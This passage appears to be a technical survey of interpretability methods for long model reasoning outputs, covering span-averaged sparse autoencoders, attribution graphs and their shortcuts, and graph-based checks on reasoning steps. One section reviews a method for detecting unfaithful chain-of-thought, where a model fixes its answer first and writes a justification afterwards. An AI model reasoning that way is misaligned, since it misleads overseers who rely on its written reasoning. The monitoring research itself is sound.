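Averaging activations before applying the dictionary assumes that a dictionary trained on single tokens can also represent an average. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using averages over whole chat turns. The error measure is the squared error divided by the mean squared length of the activations, so an output of all zeros would score 1.

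| Dictionary | Error on averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Trained on averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The token dictionary's error more than doubles on averages, and the dictionary trained on averages is worse than useless on single tokens. The nested dictionary is a compromise in which half of the features have to reconstruct the average and all of them together reconstruct each token.

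These turns averaged about 170 tokens. The average over a 20-token sentence should be more like an ordinary activation, so the loss may be smaller, but an analyst should measure it before relying on the features. It also helps to leave the first token of the text out of any average, because in many models its activations are far larger than the rest and would dominate the result.

### Describing a passage and telling it apart

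The same researchers compared how well different lists of 128 features describe a turn. For the token dictionary, they pooled each feature by its sum (which gives the same ranking as the mean) or its maximum, and kept the 128 highest. Using 2,000 turns, they then had a language model pick the right text out of ten from a feature list, and judge which of two lists better covered a 24-part summary of the text.

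| Feature list | Right text picked | Comparisons won on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Token dictionary, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token dictionary, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Dictionary trained on averages | 73.9% | 87.9% |

The maximum preserves rare details that set one passage apart from others, so it suits an auditor. The dictionary trained on averages gives a better overview. For example, one turn contained the false claim that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The dictionary trained on averages had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the token dictionary's list included features for digits and arithmetic but none for a mistake.

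Whether the sum or the maximum gives better coverage is less clear. The maximum won more of the pairwise comparisons, but the sum did slightly better when the judge ranked all the lists at once. The judge's results were also sensitive to small changes in setup. When the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format, its preference for the dictionary trained on averages dropped to 49.1%, no better than chance.

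The method also seemed to work on much longer spans. When a 30,023-token computer graphics paper was treated as one span, the dictionary trained on averages had active features for computer graphics, while the token dictionary's list had none. But this paper was one of two documents chosen by hand from about 50, and neither was a model's reasoning. The scored comparisons also didn't include averaging first and then applying an ordinary dictionary, so the only evidence on that procedure is its high reconstruction error.

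### Features that depend less on single words

A feature that depends on the word "wait" will miss sentences that express doubt without it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested whether training on longer chunks of text helps. They used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained every dictionary on the same billion tokens of general text, with 65,536 features and an average of 128 active. The chunks had between 32 and 512 tokens.

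The Mean-Chunk dictionary reconstructs the average activation of a chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk's average activation, which rewards features for content that the two chunks share. Joint-Chunk does both. The baselines were an ordinary token dictionary and Temporal, a token dictionary trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features. In most tests, the baselines encoded each token and then averaged the features.

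A language model reviewed ten passages that strongly activated each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its passages shared a concept and no rule about wording or format was enough to explain the pattern. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of features from the ordinary token dictionary.

Cross-Chunk was better at matching passages. The task was to take one chunk and find another from the same document among 749 candidates, although the two shared few words. The right chunk was in Cross-Chunk's top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. But when Wang and colleagues checked whether scientific papers from the same field had similar features, the token dictionaries did better than the chunk dictionaries in economics and mathematics.

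The test closest to reasoning used passages that a language model wrote to show one of five patterns, such as planning or backtracking. For each dictionary, the researchers chose one feature per pattern and set its threshold to keep false alarms on ordinary text to at most 5%. They then tested the features on versions of the passages rewritten without the words that signal the pattern. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while both token dictionaries detected under 5%.

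That gap probably overstates the advantage. The rewriting removed the words that had activated the token dictionaries' features, so the test was especially hard for them. On the original passages, Temporal had the highest recall. The scoring method also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues pooled the ordinary token dictionary's features over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rejection rate on the decoys, which contained the telltale words without any backtracking, rose by 24 points.

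A bigger gap in the evidence for long outputs is that the model processed each training chunk separately, with positions restarting from zero, so the activations contained no information from earlier in the document. A sentence near token 9,000 of the example output follows thousands of tokens of reasoning, so its average activations may be quite different. The shortest chunk was also longer than the example's sentences.

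### Recording only what a step adds

An average mixes what a sentence adds with what the model already knew from the preceding text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, tried to separate the two. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the previous steps $C_k$, a separator and the current step $s_k$. The program turns the encoder's last hidden state into a sparse vector:

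$$\mathbf{z}_k = \text{ReLU}(W\,\mathcal{E}([C_k; \text{SEP}; s_k])_{\text{last}} + \mathbf{b})$$

A second small language model, the decoder, receives the previous steps and $\mathbf{z}_k$ and has to write out the current step. Because the decoder already has the previous steps, $\mathbf{z}_k$ only needs to contain what is new in the current one. A penalty on the size of $\mathbf{z}_k$ discourages including anything more. When the researchers decoded a vector in the context of a different problem, language-model judges found almost nothing from the original context in the output.

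They built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, and trained both on worked mathematics solutions and code. They then trained small classifiers to predict properties of a step from its features. The token-level baselines used either the features of the step's last token or a trained combination of the features of all its tokens.

| Property of the step | Simple guess | Last token | All tokens | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
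|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, GSM8K problems | 70.5% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correct, MATH-500 problems | 70.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Follows from earlier steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 60.6% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in predicted length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The step-level features did best at predicting whether a step follows from the earlier ones. For correctness, they were ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and slightly behind on the harder MATH-500. Their very strong result for length is little evidence about reasoning, because the encoder has read the whole step and is trained to help the decoder reproduce it, so the length should be easy to recover. The result doesn't show that a model represents a step's length before writing it.

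Yang and colleagues also used the correctness classifier to weight votes among 16 sampled answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.2% with a plain majority vote to 46.8% with the weighted vote for the Qwen model, and from 16.6% to 19.4% for the Llama model.

Applying such an encoder to the example takes little compute. If it rereads all the earlier text for each of the 500 sentences, it processes 2.5 million tokens, which takes a 0.5-billion-parameter model about five seconds at the theoretical speed. The main drawback is that the features describe how a small, separately trained model encodes the step, not what was active in the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote it.

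### A short list of reasoning behaviours

For an overview of 500 sentences, a dozen well-chosen labels may be more useful than thousands of features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* describes span dictionaries with 5 to 50 features, trained on activations averaged over each sentence from nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that each sentence involves one to three kinds of reasoning. A language model named each feature based on 100 sentences that strongly activated it and 100 random sentences from the same group.

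The researchers scored each set of labels on how consistently a language model could apply them, how well they covered the sentences and how little they overlapped. Overall, the scores levelled off at 10 to 20 features, and the sets chosen for individual models had 5 to 15. At that size, the labels for the example output would fit in about 5 kB.

Such small dictionaries are also unusually stable. The researchers trained a 15-feature dictionary five times from different random starting points, and 93.3% of features had a close match in each of the other runs. They cite about 30% for large dictionaries. For the same model, 14 of the 15 labels agreed with a label written by a person.

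There is some evidence that the categories matter for the model's behaviour. The researchers steered a base model towards whichever category the reasoning model's dictionary indicated at each point. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model, compared with 20–28% when steering towards random categories. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the method closed 11% of the gap on average.

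With a list this short, an analyst can identify what kind of step a sentence is but not its subject, and rare behaviours have no category. The categories also lean towards mathematics, with features devoted to numerical calculation, even though the researchers drew their prompts from many subjects. They compared dictionary sizes and layers, which doesn't show whether pooled token features would give an equally good list.

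In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read only the delimiter token at the end of each step, rather than averaging. They trained a dictionary with 2,048 features on the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 500 mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled the steps as reflection, backtracking or other. The features most active in reflection and backtracking had similar decoder directions, so the dictionary separated these two behaviours from other steps better than from each other.

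Removing the reflection direction while the model was writing made it check its work less, and adding the direction made it check more. In a worked example, the final answer stayed the same while the reasoning became shorter or longer. The delimiter evidently carries information that affects how the model continues, but Nikankin and colleagues' probes suggest that it doesn't contain all the information in the step.

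### Pooled features and causes

A pooled table shows which features occur together, but not whether one causes another. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, averaged the activations of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt and trained a dictionary of 256 features, 13 of them active per prompt. For each of three question sets, they took the 64 most frequently active features, fitted linear equations that predict each feature from the others without allowing loops, and used the coefficients as the edges of a graph.

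They then switched off features with many outgoing edges and compared the effect with switching off random features. The ratio was 5.65, against 3.38 and 2.48 for two simpler ways of choosing features and 1.03 for a random choice. But they switched the features off in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2, and a feature with many outgoing edges will have large effects in equations built from those edges. Meherab and colleagues also point out that many random features had no outgoing edges, so their effect was close to zero.

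The graph therefore describes correlations between prompts, and there is no evidence yet that GPT-2 computes anything in that order. Because the method uses one vector per prompt, it also can't show the order of reasoning steps. The prompts were very short, averaging about 23 and 10 words in two of the three sets, and the researchers used the same 300 examples per set for training and evaluation.

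In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) intervened on Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. Their study is relevant to the common shortcut of keeping only the strongest features after pooling. They gave both models the same GSM8K problems with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They then copied feature values from the run with worked examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They copied either the $K$ features that differed most between the two runs or $K$ random features, with $K$ between 2 and 128.

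In the larger model, random features often helped more than the top ones, and Chen and colleagues give an example of an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3. In the smaller model, neither choice helped reliably. The researchers conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If so, a list of the top 64 features per sentence could leave out much of that information.

Copying two random features should usually change nothing, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive at any given token. Part of the gain may instead come from replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which happens whichever features the program copies. Running the model on the reconstruction without copying any features would measure that part. The experiment also covered only the last token of the prompt, at layer 2, and the models wrote no reasoning,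 so it did not test whether the result applies to reasoning outputs or to features pooled over a sentence.

### Where to cut the text

All of these procedures need boundaries between sentences or steps, and most researchers set them with simple rules. Yang and colleagues cut at punctuation or line breaks. Punctuation works for prose, but a full stop can also be a decimal point, part of an abbreviation or the end of a list number, and a long formula or block of code may contain none. A single token can also contain both a full stop and the line break after it, and the natural choice is to assign it to the sentence it ends.

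Step markers, such as blank lines or "Step 3", follow the model's own layout and are easy to find, but one step may have 5 tokens and the next 300. Fixed-length chunks, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, are easier to compare, but they split sentences across chunks.

Length matters because a longer span has more chances to activate a feature. If a feature is active at 1% of tokens, regardless of what the text is about, it will appear in 18% of 20-token spans and 63% of 100-token spans. Comparing spans by their maximum activation would therefore make the feature look characteristic of long steps. The mean doesn't have this bias, though it is noisier for short spans. Averaging the model's activations before applying the dictionary is more likely to lose a briefly active feature in a long span than in a short one.

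A program can also learn the boundaries from the activations, by looking for places where they change. One way is to choose the division into spans that minimises

$$\sum_{S} \sum_{t \in S} \lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_S \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of spans})$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer, longer spans. For one layer of the example output, with spans of at most 100 tokens, there are about a million candidate spans. Running totals make each of them quick to score, so the whole search takes less compute than encoding the layer.

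Learned boundaries can follow a change of topic in the middle of a sentence, but they may fall at different places in different layers, which makes the layers' features hard to line up. The spans will also look more uniform than the text is, because the program chooses them for uniformity. None of the span dictionaries described above uses learned boundaries, so sentences are the safer default. Whichever rule is used, the analyst should save the token positions of the boundaries, since a different sentence splitter would produce a different table.

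### What pooling loses

Taking the maximum, mean or count of a feature's values across tokens discards their order. Suppose a feature for doubting a result is active at the start of a sentence and one for accepting it is active at the end. The pooled values would be the same if the features had been active in the reverse order.

Pooling also loses which concept belonged to which entity. After "Ana has 3 apples and Ben has 5", the pooled list may contain features for Ana, Ben, 3 and 5, but nothing that connects Ana with 3. A dictionary could in principle have a feature for "Ana has 3", because the activations at "3" already contain information about Ana, but few such combinations are common enough in the training text to get their own feature.

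The third loss is the position of the token where a concept first appeared. Suppose a sentence works out a sum, and a feature for the correct total is active somewhere in it. The maximum is the same whether the feature is active at the second token or only at the nineteenth, but in the first case the model may have had the total before it wrote the calculation, while in the second the feature may just reflect the digits already written.

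If the program encodes each token before combining the features, it can save the position of the first token where each feature is active, using one byte per feature. These positions recover the timing and some of the order, but not the links between concepts and entities. Averaging first loses the positions. To recover them, the analyst has to encode the sentence's 20 tokens one by one, which requires running the model again on all the text up to that point unless the raw activations are still on disk.

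## Building smaller graphs for selected tokens and sentences

A pooled table lists the features in a sentence but not the links between them. Finding those links requires an attribution graph, but a complete graph of the example output would take up a petabyte. Analysts therefore build a partial graph, and they need to know what each shortcut leaves out.

### Growing the graph from the output

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can avoid computing the nodes that pruning would discard by growing the graph backwards from the output:

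1. Run a backward pass from each output node to get its incoming edges.
2. Rescale the edges into every explored node so that their absolute values sum to 1, and score all the nodes found so far by their influence on the output.
3. Run a backward pass from each of the $k$ unexplored features with the highest scores. These features now count as explored.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of explored nodes reaches the budget.

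An unexplored feature has outgoing edges but no incoming ones yet, so the scoring treats it like an error node, which receives influence but passes none further back. Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from feature A, 30% from B and 20% from C. The program explores A first and finds that 40% of A's input comes from C and 60% from D. C's influence rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, above B's 0.3, so the program explores C next.

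Scores can only rise during the search, since exploring a node adds paths without removing any. A feature that acts through many weak intermediates may therefore stay below the cutoff until the budget runs out. A large $k$ uses the GPU more efficiently but relies on older scores.

The edges the program computes are the same as in the complete graph, and the size of the missing part is known. All influence on the output traces back to an input token, an error node or an unexplored feature, and the three shares sum to 1. If 35% traces back to unexplored features, a bigger budget could explain some of it. Explaining the share from error nodes would take a better dictionary, so it makes sense to report the two shares separately.

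*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) keeps them apart in this way. It builds attribution graphs for models that generate images from text, with 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, together about a sixth of the length of the example output. It limits each graph to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on an H100, or 2.4 seconds per pass. At that rate, a graph with 7,500 explored nodes would take five hours, compared with the theoretical figure of four minutes for a token at the end of the example output. The models and software differ, but this is another sign that the theoretical times are optimistic.

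Another option is to choose all the nodes at once. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds graphs of neurons and describes them automatically, runs a backward pass from the sum of the five highest logits. It keeps the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of that sum and computes edges only between those. Building graphs this way for 10,000 short addition prompts took about six hours on four GPUs, or about nine GPU-seconds per prompt. On a long output, more neurons may each contribute a smaller share of a prediction, so a fixed threshold of 0.5% could miss many of them.

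### Pruning the result

Growing the graph greedily limits the number of backward passes, while pruning makes the finished graph easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues chose their pruning thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges by hand. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

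Some evidence supports pruning by influence. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off every feature in turn and measured the change in the model's output. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of switching off the source feature was 0.72. A feature with little influence is therefore usually safe to drop, at least on short prompts.

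The savings from greedy construction and pruning don't simply multiply. Mazur and colleagues applied the same two thresholds to graphs they had already grown greedily and merged across positions. Pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10, and raised the graph's average error by about 4 percentage points. At that rate, a graph with 7,500 nodes would shrink to about 3,100, rather than the 750 that a tenfold reduction would leave.

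### Limiting the graph to recent tokens

A program can also ignore every source outside a window, such as the last 1,000 tokens before the target. The model still processes the whole text. The edges inside the window stay exact because attention only carries information forwards, so every path from a source in the window to the target stays inside the window.

With this window, 7,500 backward passes near the end of the example output take about 12 seconds at the theoretical speed instead of four minutes. The memory needed for edges from all possible sources falls from 346 GB to 35 GB.

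Because a target's input is the sum of its incoming edges and some constants, the program can find the contribution from outside the window by subtraction:

$$\text{outside} = h_t - \text{constants} - \sum_{s \in \text{window}} A_{s \to t}$$

It should add this amount to the graph as a separate node before rescaling the edges. Otherwise the edges from inside the window will sum to 1, and the graph will look complete even if most of the input came from outside it. The subtraction gives only a net amount, so a small result can hide large positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

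Arora and colleagues measured how far back in the text neurons draw their information. They picked 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated each one most, and calculated how much each input token contributed to the activation. The eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers. They also identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the model's score for the actual next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time.

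A window of eight tokens is therefore too short, but the study can't show whether 1,000 would be enough, because its passages were at most 128 tokens long. Transcoder features may also behave differently from neurons. In later layers, most of the attribution went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which the researchers left out of their results. A windowed graph should give that token its own node too, or it may dominate the contribution from outside the window.

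A window leaves out any cause that comes before it. In the earlier case of a slip at token 2,000 and a wrong answer at token 9,000, the window before the answer contains at most later copies of the wrong number. The user's question, the definition of a variable and a plan from the start of the reasoning can also fall outside it.

One safeguard is to run the first backward pass, from the output, over the whole text. This takes a fraction of a second in theory and gives the direct contribution of every earlier token. The analyst can then add the question and any strongly contributing tokens to the window. Features inside the window may also have distant causes, so the 100 or so most influential nodes should get full-length passes.

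### One target for a whole sentence

An analyst may want the causes of a whole sentence instead of a single feature. Let $G$ be a group of targets, such as all the active features in the sentence. With the edge formula for per-layer transcoders, the total direct effect of a source $s$ on the group is

$$\sum_{t \in G} A_{s \to t} = \sum_{t \in G} a_s\, \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, \mathbf{e}_t = a_s\, \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} \Big( \sum_{t \in G} J_{s \to t}\, \mathbf{e}_t \Big)$$

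The source's activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_s$ are the same for every target, so they can move outside the sum. The program can then compute the part in brackets in a single backward pass by adding each target's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ at that target's layer and token. If attention patterns and normalisation factors are frozen, the result is the source's exact contribution to the group's summed input. *Efficient and Faithful Multi-Token Attribution for Reasoning LLMs* uses a similar method to score tokens without using features.

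Opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a source adds 3 to the input of a "19" feature and subtracts 3 from the input of a "20" feature. Its total effect on the pair is zero, so it disappears from the graph, although it may have determined the answer. *ADAG* has the same weakness when it adds up five logits. A neuron that raises one candidate and lowers another by the same amount gets a score of zero, and the program drops it.

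Adding up absolute values would solve this, but it takes a separate pass for every target. A less expensive check is to multiply each target's vector by a random sign $r_t$, either +1 or −1, and repeat the pass with new signs. The average square of the result approaches the sum of the squared edges:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t \in G} r_t\, A_{s \to t}\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{t \in G} A_{s \to t}^2$$

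In the example with +3 and −3, the signed sum is 0 half the time and 6 or −6 otherwise, so its average square is 18, which equals $3^2 + 3^2$. Ten passes give a rough estimate of this average, which is enough to flag a source with strong edges and a total near zero.

Treating all the features in one layer of one sentence as a single target would reduce the example from 23 million backward passes to 18,000, which would take about four minutes in theory. But each group would combine up to 1,280 active values with different meanings, and many of their inputs would cancel. Grouping only the occurrences of the same feature within a sentence is much safer, because a source is likely to push them all in the same direction. But it would still require 7.7 million passes if each feature is active at three tokens of a sentence on average.

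### Merging sources across positions

Mazur and colleagues add up sources instead of targets. If a feature is active at many positions, they replace its separate nodes with one and sum the edges:

$$\bar{A}_{i \to t} = \sum_p A_{(i,p) \to t}$$

Here $i$ is a feature in a particular layer and $p$ is a position. Graphs for image features had a median of 10,356 nodes before merging and about a tenth as many afterwards. The researchers point out that the sum can hide cancellation here too. But they merge the nodes after the backward passes, so a program can keep the separate edges and check them. This order also means that merging saves storage and reading time but doesn't reduce the number of backward passes.

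Merging positions suits images because people usually want to know which features took part, not where. In a long derivation, the same feature may be active in sentences 40 and 400 for different reasons, and merging the two would connect unrelated steps. Merging positions only within a sentence is safer.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) keeps the order of the text while combining results from many examples. The same role can fall at different positions and take up different numbers of tokens, so the method uses a schema that divides every example into labelled spans in a fixed order. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war". In another example it could be "Black Plague", and the method treats both as the same position.

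An analyst with 1,000 outputs could use labels such as "restates the problem", "first attempt" and "check" to find recurring links. This only works if the outputs share a structure. One output may backtrack five times and another not at all, so a single set of labels may not fit both.

### Judging reasoning steps from their graphs

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a separate graph for each step of a model's reasoning. Their method, CRV, uses each graph's shape to predict whether that step is correct.

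The study used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders of 131,072 features. This is the same size as in the worked example, but 128 features are active per token in each layer instead of 64. Each graph starts from the last token of a step and has at most 4,096 feature nodes. After pruning, a program summarises the graph as a list of numbers, such as the count of active features in each layer, the average influence of the nodes and the density of the edges. A standard classifier then learns to recognise incorrect steps from these numbers.

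The tasks were logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. The table gives AUROC values, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50. The best of ten baselines was always a simple measure of the model's confidence based on its logits.

| Task | Steps | Incorrect steps | CRV | Best baseline | Best probe on activations | CRV's false alarms when it catches 95% of errors |
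|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the method is far from a usable error detector. If 33 of the 500 sentences in the example were wrong and CRV performed as it did on GSM8K, it would flag about 370 correct sentences to catch 31 of the wrong ones.

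It is less clear that the method's performance comes from the edges. Leaving out the numbers that describe the graph's structure lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the nodes' activations and influence scores lowered it to 88.3. A classifier that used only feature activations would need no backward passes and would have been a useful baseline. The probes also look suspiciously weak. On two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had done any computation, which suggests that they learned little from the later layers.

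The classifier doesn't transfer well between tasks. After training on arithmetic it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, and after training on GSM8K it scored 45.8 on logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, so an analyst would need labelled steps from similar problems.

Long reasoning outputs differ from this data in several ways:

- The solutions were short. One arithmetic solution in the paper has four brief steps, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided models that search and backtrack.
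- They discarded every step after the first error, because it is hard to say whether a correct calculation with a wrong number counts as correct. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes writes many such steps.
- A larger language model supplied the labels. On the two synthetic tasks, a program also had to agree. In a sample of those tasks, people agreed with the larger model on 84% of steps, and most of the disagreements came after an earlier error.

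A graph built from the last token of a step also explains what the model is about to write next, not why it wrote a wrong digit in the middle of the step. Zhao and colleagues tried starting from the last token of the previous step. This worked less well on logic and arithmetic but made no difference on GSM8K (70.3 against 70.2), so some of the signal on GSM8K is present before the model writes the step.

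The graphs can still help explain individual errors. When the model calculated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph showed a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. After the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed a second error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These are selected examples, and there is no estimate of how often such repairs work.

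Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine use. Building one graph for each of the example output's 500 sentences would take about seven hours at the theoretical speed, or about nine days if the software ran 30 times slower.

### Checking whether written reasoning is faithful

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* reduces the graphs further. Its method, CIE-Scorer, predicts whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A correct solution can still be unfaithful, for instance if the model settled on the answer first and justified it afterwards.

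After discarding low-entropy tokens, the program replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model finish the sentence again. The token's score depends on how much this changes the meaning of the sentence and the model's next predictions:

$$I = N\,(1 + \beta H)$$

where $N$ measures the change, $H$ is the entropy, and both are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. If half the tokens in the example got past the entropy filter, this would require generating roughly 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the 250 million for resampling every sentence.

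The program keeps the few highest-scoring tokens in each sentence. It builds the graph from the last of these tokens and allows only features at the selected tokens as sources. This excludes direct links from earlier sentences, so the graphs can't show how one reasoning step led to another.

A neural network then turns each sentence's graph into a vector. For comparison, the program represents each sentence by a second vector, its average activations at one layer. It links the sentences by order and similarity, once for each kind of vector, and measures the distance between the two structures. It treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

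The tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and questions from four sources. People had labelled the reasoning on these questions as faithful or unfaithful. A method gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the unfaithful cases with few false alarms.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | Best other method, accuracy | CRV, accuracy | CIE-Scorer, F1 | Best other method, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
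| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0% | 57.5% | out of memory | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Biology (HLE) | 78.0% | 70.2% | out of memory | 79.7% | 76.2% |

Accuracy improves substantially on three of the four sets, but F1 improves by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. On all but the biology questions, the best F1 among the other methods came from a language model that read the reasoning with a detailed set of criteria.

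The choice of tokens affected accuracy, which averaged 75.5% over the four sets with the full method, 69% when the program used only the replacement test and 65.5% when it used only entropy. This fits the earlier evidence that high entropy alone is a poor guide to importance.

CIE-Scorer used about half as much memory as CRV and built its graphs from 62–69% fewer tokens. It ran 68% faster on TruthfulQA and 47% faster on AQuA, the two datasets where CRV finished on an 80 GB GPU. These are relative savings on ordinary question-answering text, so they don't show that the method can handle 10,000 tokens.

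The distance is a classifier's score, like CRV's, because the researchers trained the network to make it small for outputs that people had labelled faithful and large for the others. It shouldn't be read as a direct measurement of unfaithfulness. The score transferred fairly well between some of the question sets, but usually lost more than half its F1 when the training or test questions were algebra.

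### Searching a graph in layers of detail

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) proposes a method for searching large graphs. The method clusters strongly connected nodes into supernodes, clusters those again, and repeats until only a coarse graph remains. A neural network then picks the relevant supernodes at each level, and the method expands only those. Finally, it tests the selected features by switching them off.

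They claim that this reduces the work for $n$ nodes from $O(2^n)$ to $O(n^2 \log n)$. The first figure is for trying every subset of nodes, which no practical method does. Ranking nodes by influence already takes only about $n^2$ operations if the program works backwards through the edges. The proof also leaves out clustering. More importantly for long outputs, the search starts from an existing graph, so it doesn't avoid the 23 million backward passes or the petabyte of edges.

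The experiments cover models from 117 million to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as adding two numbers modulo 113, sorting five integers and resolving pronouns. On modular addition, the program found 49 nodes in the smallest model that alone preserved 97% of its accuracy, and 347 in the largest that preserved 82%. ACDC, a widely used older method, ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters. These results suggest that the program can handle larger models, but the experiments didn't test longer texts because all the inputs were short.

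Even the claim about model size needs better evidence. The running time for the 70-billion-parameter model is 28,400 seconds in one table and 28.4 hours in another, which is more than three times as long. The paper also reports a four-hour "exhaustive" search of GPT-2 Small, but trying every subset of even 100 features would be impossible, so that search must have covered far fewer candidates. Removing the hierarchy seems to have made the method about three times slower and lowered the preserved accuracy on modular arithmetic from 91% to 89%. The hierarchy's speedup is useful, but far smaller than the difference between $2^n$ and $n^2 \log n$.

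Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs leave out attention and that a graph with 347 nodes may be too large for a person to understand. Clustering could still help an analyst navigate a greedily constructed graph of a few thousand nodes. Showing that it helps with long outputs would require testing it on increasingly long texts with the same model.

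## Following influence back through thousands of generated tokens

A partial graph makes it manageable to explain one token or sentence, but the explanation ends at the embeddings of the input tokens. This is a natural place to stop for the Dallas prompt, because a person wrote the whole input. For a token near the end of the example output, the model wrote almost all of the input, and each token it wrote needs its own explanation.

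### Where a graph breaks off

Each generated token is sampled from the model's logits. Because sampling is a discrete choice, no derivative runs from the chosen token's embedding back to those logits. To trace influence further back, the analyst has to build another graph that targets the chosen token's logit. Zhao and colleagues built a graph from each reasoning step back to the input tokens, but they didn't connect the graphs of successive steps.

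The additional graph explains why the model gave the token its probability, but the token was then sampled at random. Suppose the slip at token 2,000 was a wrong digit with a probability of 2%, while the correct digit had 98%. The graph can show why the wrong digit had a 2% probability, but most reruns from that point would have produced the correct one. By default, circuit-tracer would leave the wrong digit out because the correct digit alone passes its 95% cutoff for output nodes, so the analyst has to specify the sampled token as a target.

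### A three-step example

Suppose a question reads: "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It sells 20 pens and gives half of the rest to a school. How many does the school get?" The model answers in three steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 96.
2. 96 − 20 = 76.
3. Half of 76 is 38.

Influence can reach "38" through the sampled words, if the model read back the "76" it had written and halved it. It can also do so through attention to internal states at earlier positions, which may contain more information than the words at those positions. If the model had already computed the answer while processing the question, step 3 could have copied it from those states, and the written calculation would have mattered little.

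A graph for "38" includes the features at every earlier position, so it covers the internal states. But it traces influence through the generated tokens only as far back as "76". Explaining "76" takes a second graph, which goes back only to "96", and explaining "96" takes a third.

Following every such link in a long output multiplies the work. If each sampled token depends strongly on three earlier ones, there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ paths to follow after eight steps. A program can keep a list of the tokens it has already explained, so that it builds at most one graph per token. But 10,000 graphs with 7,500 nodes each still take 75 million backward passes, three times as many as the complete graph, because separate graphs recompute many of the same edges.

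### Adding up influence between sentences

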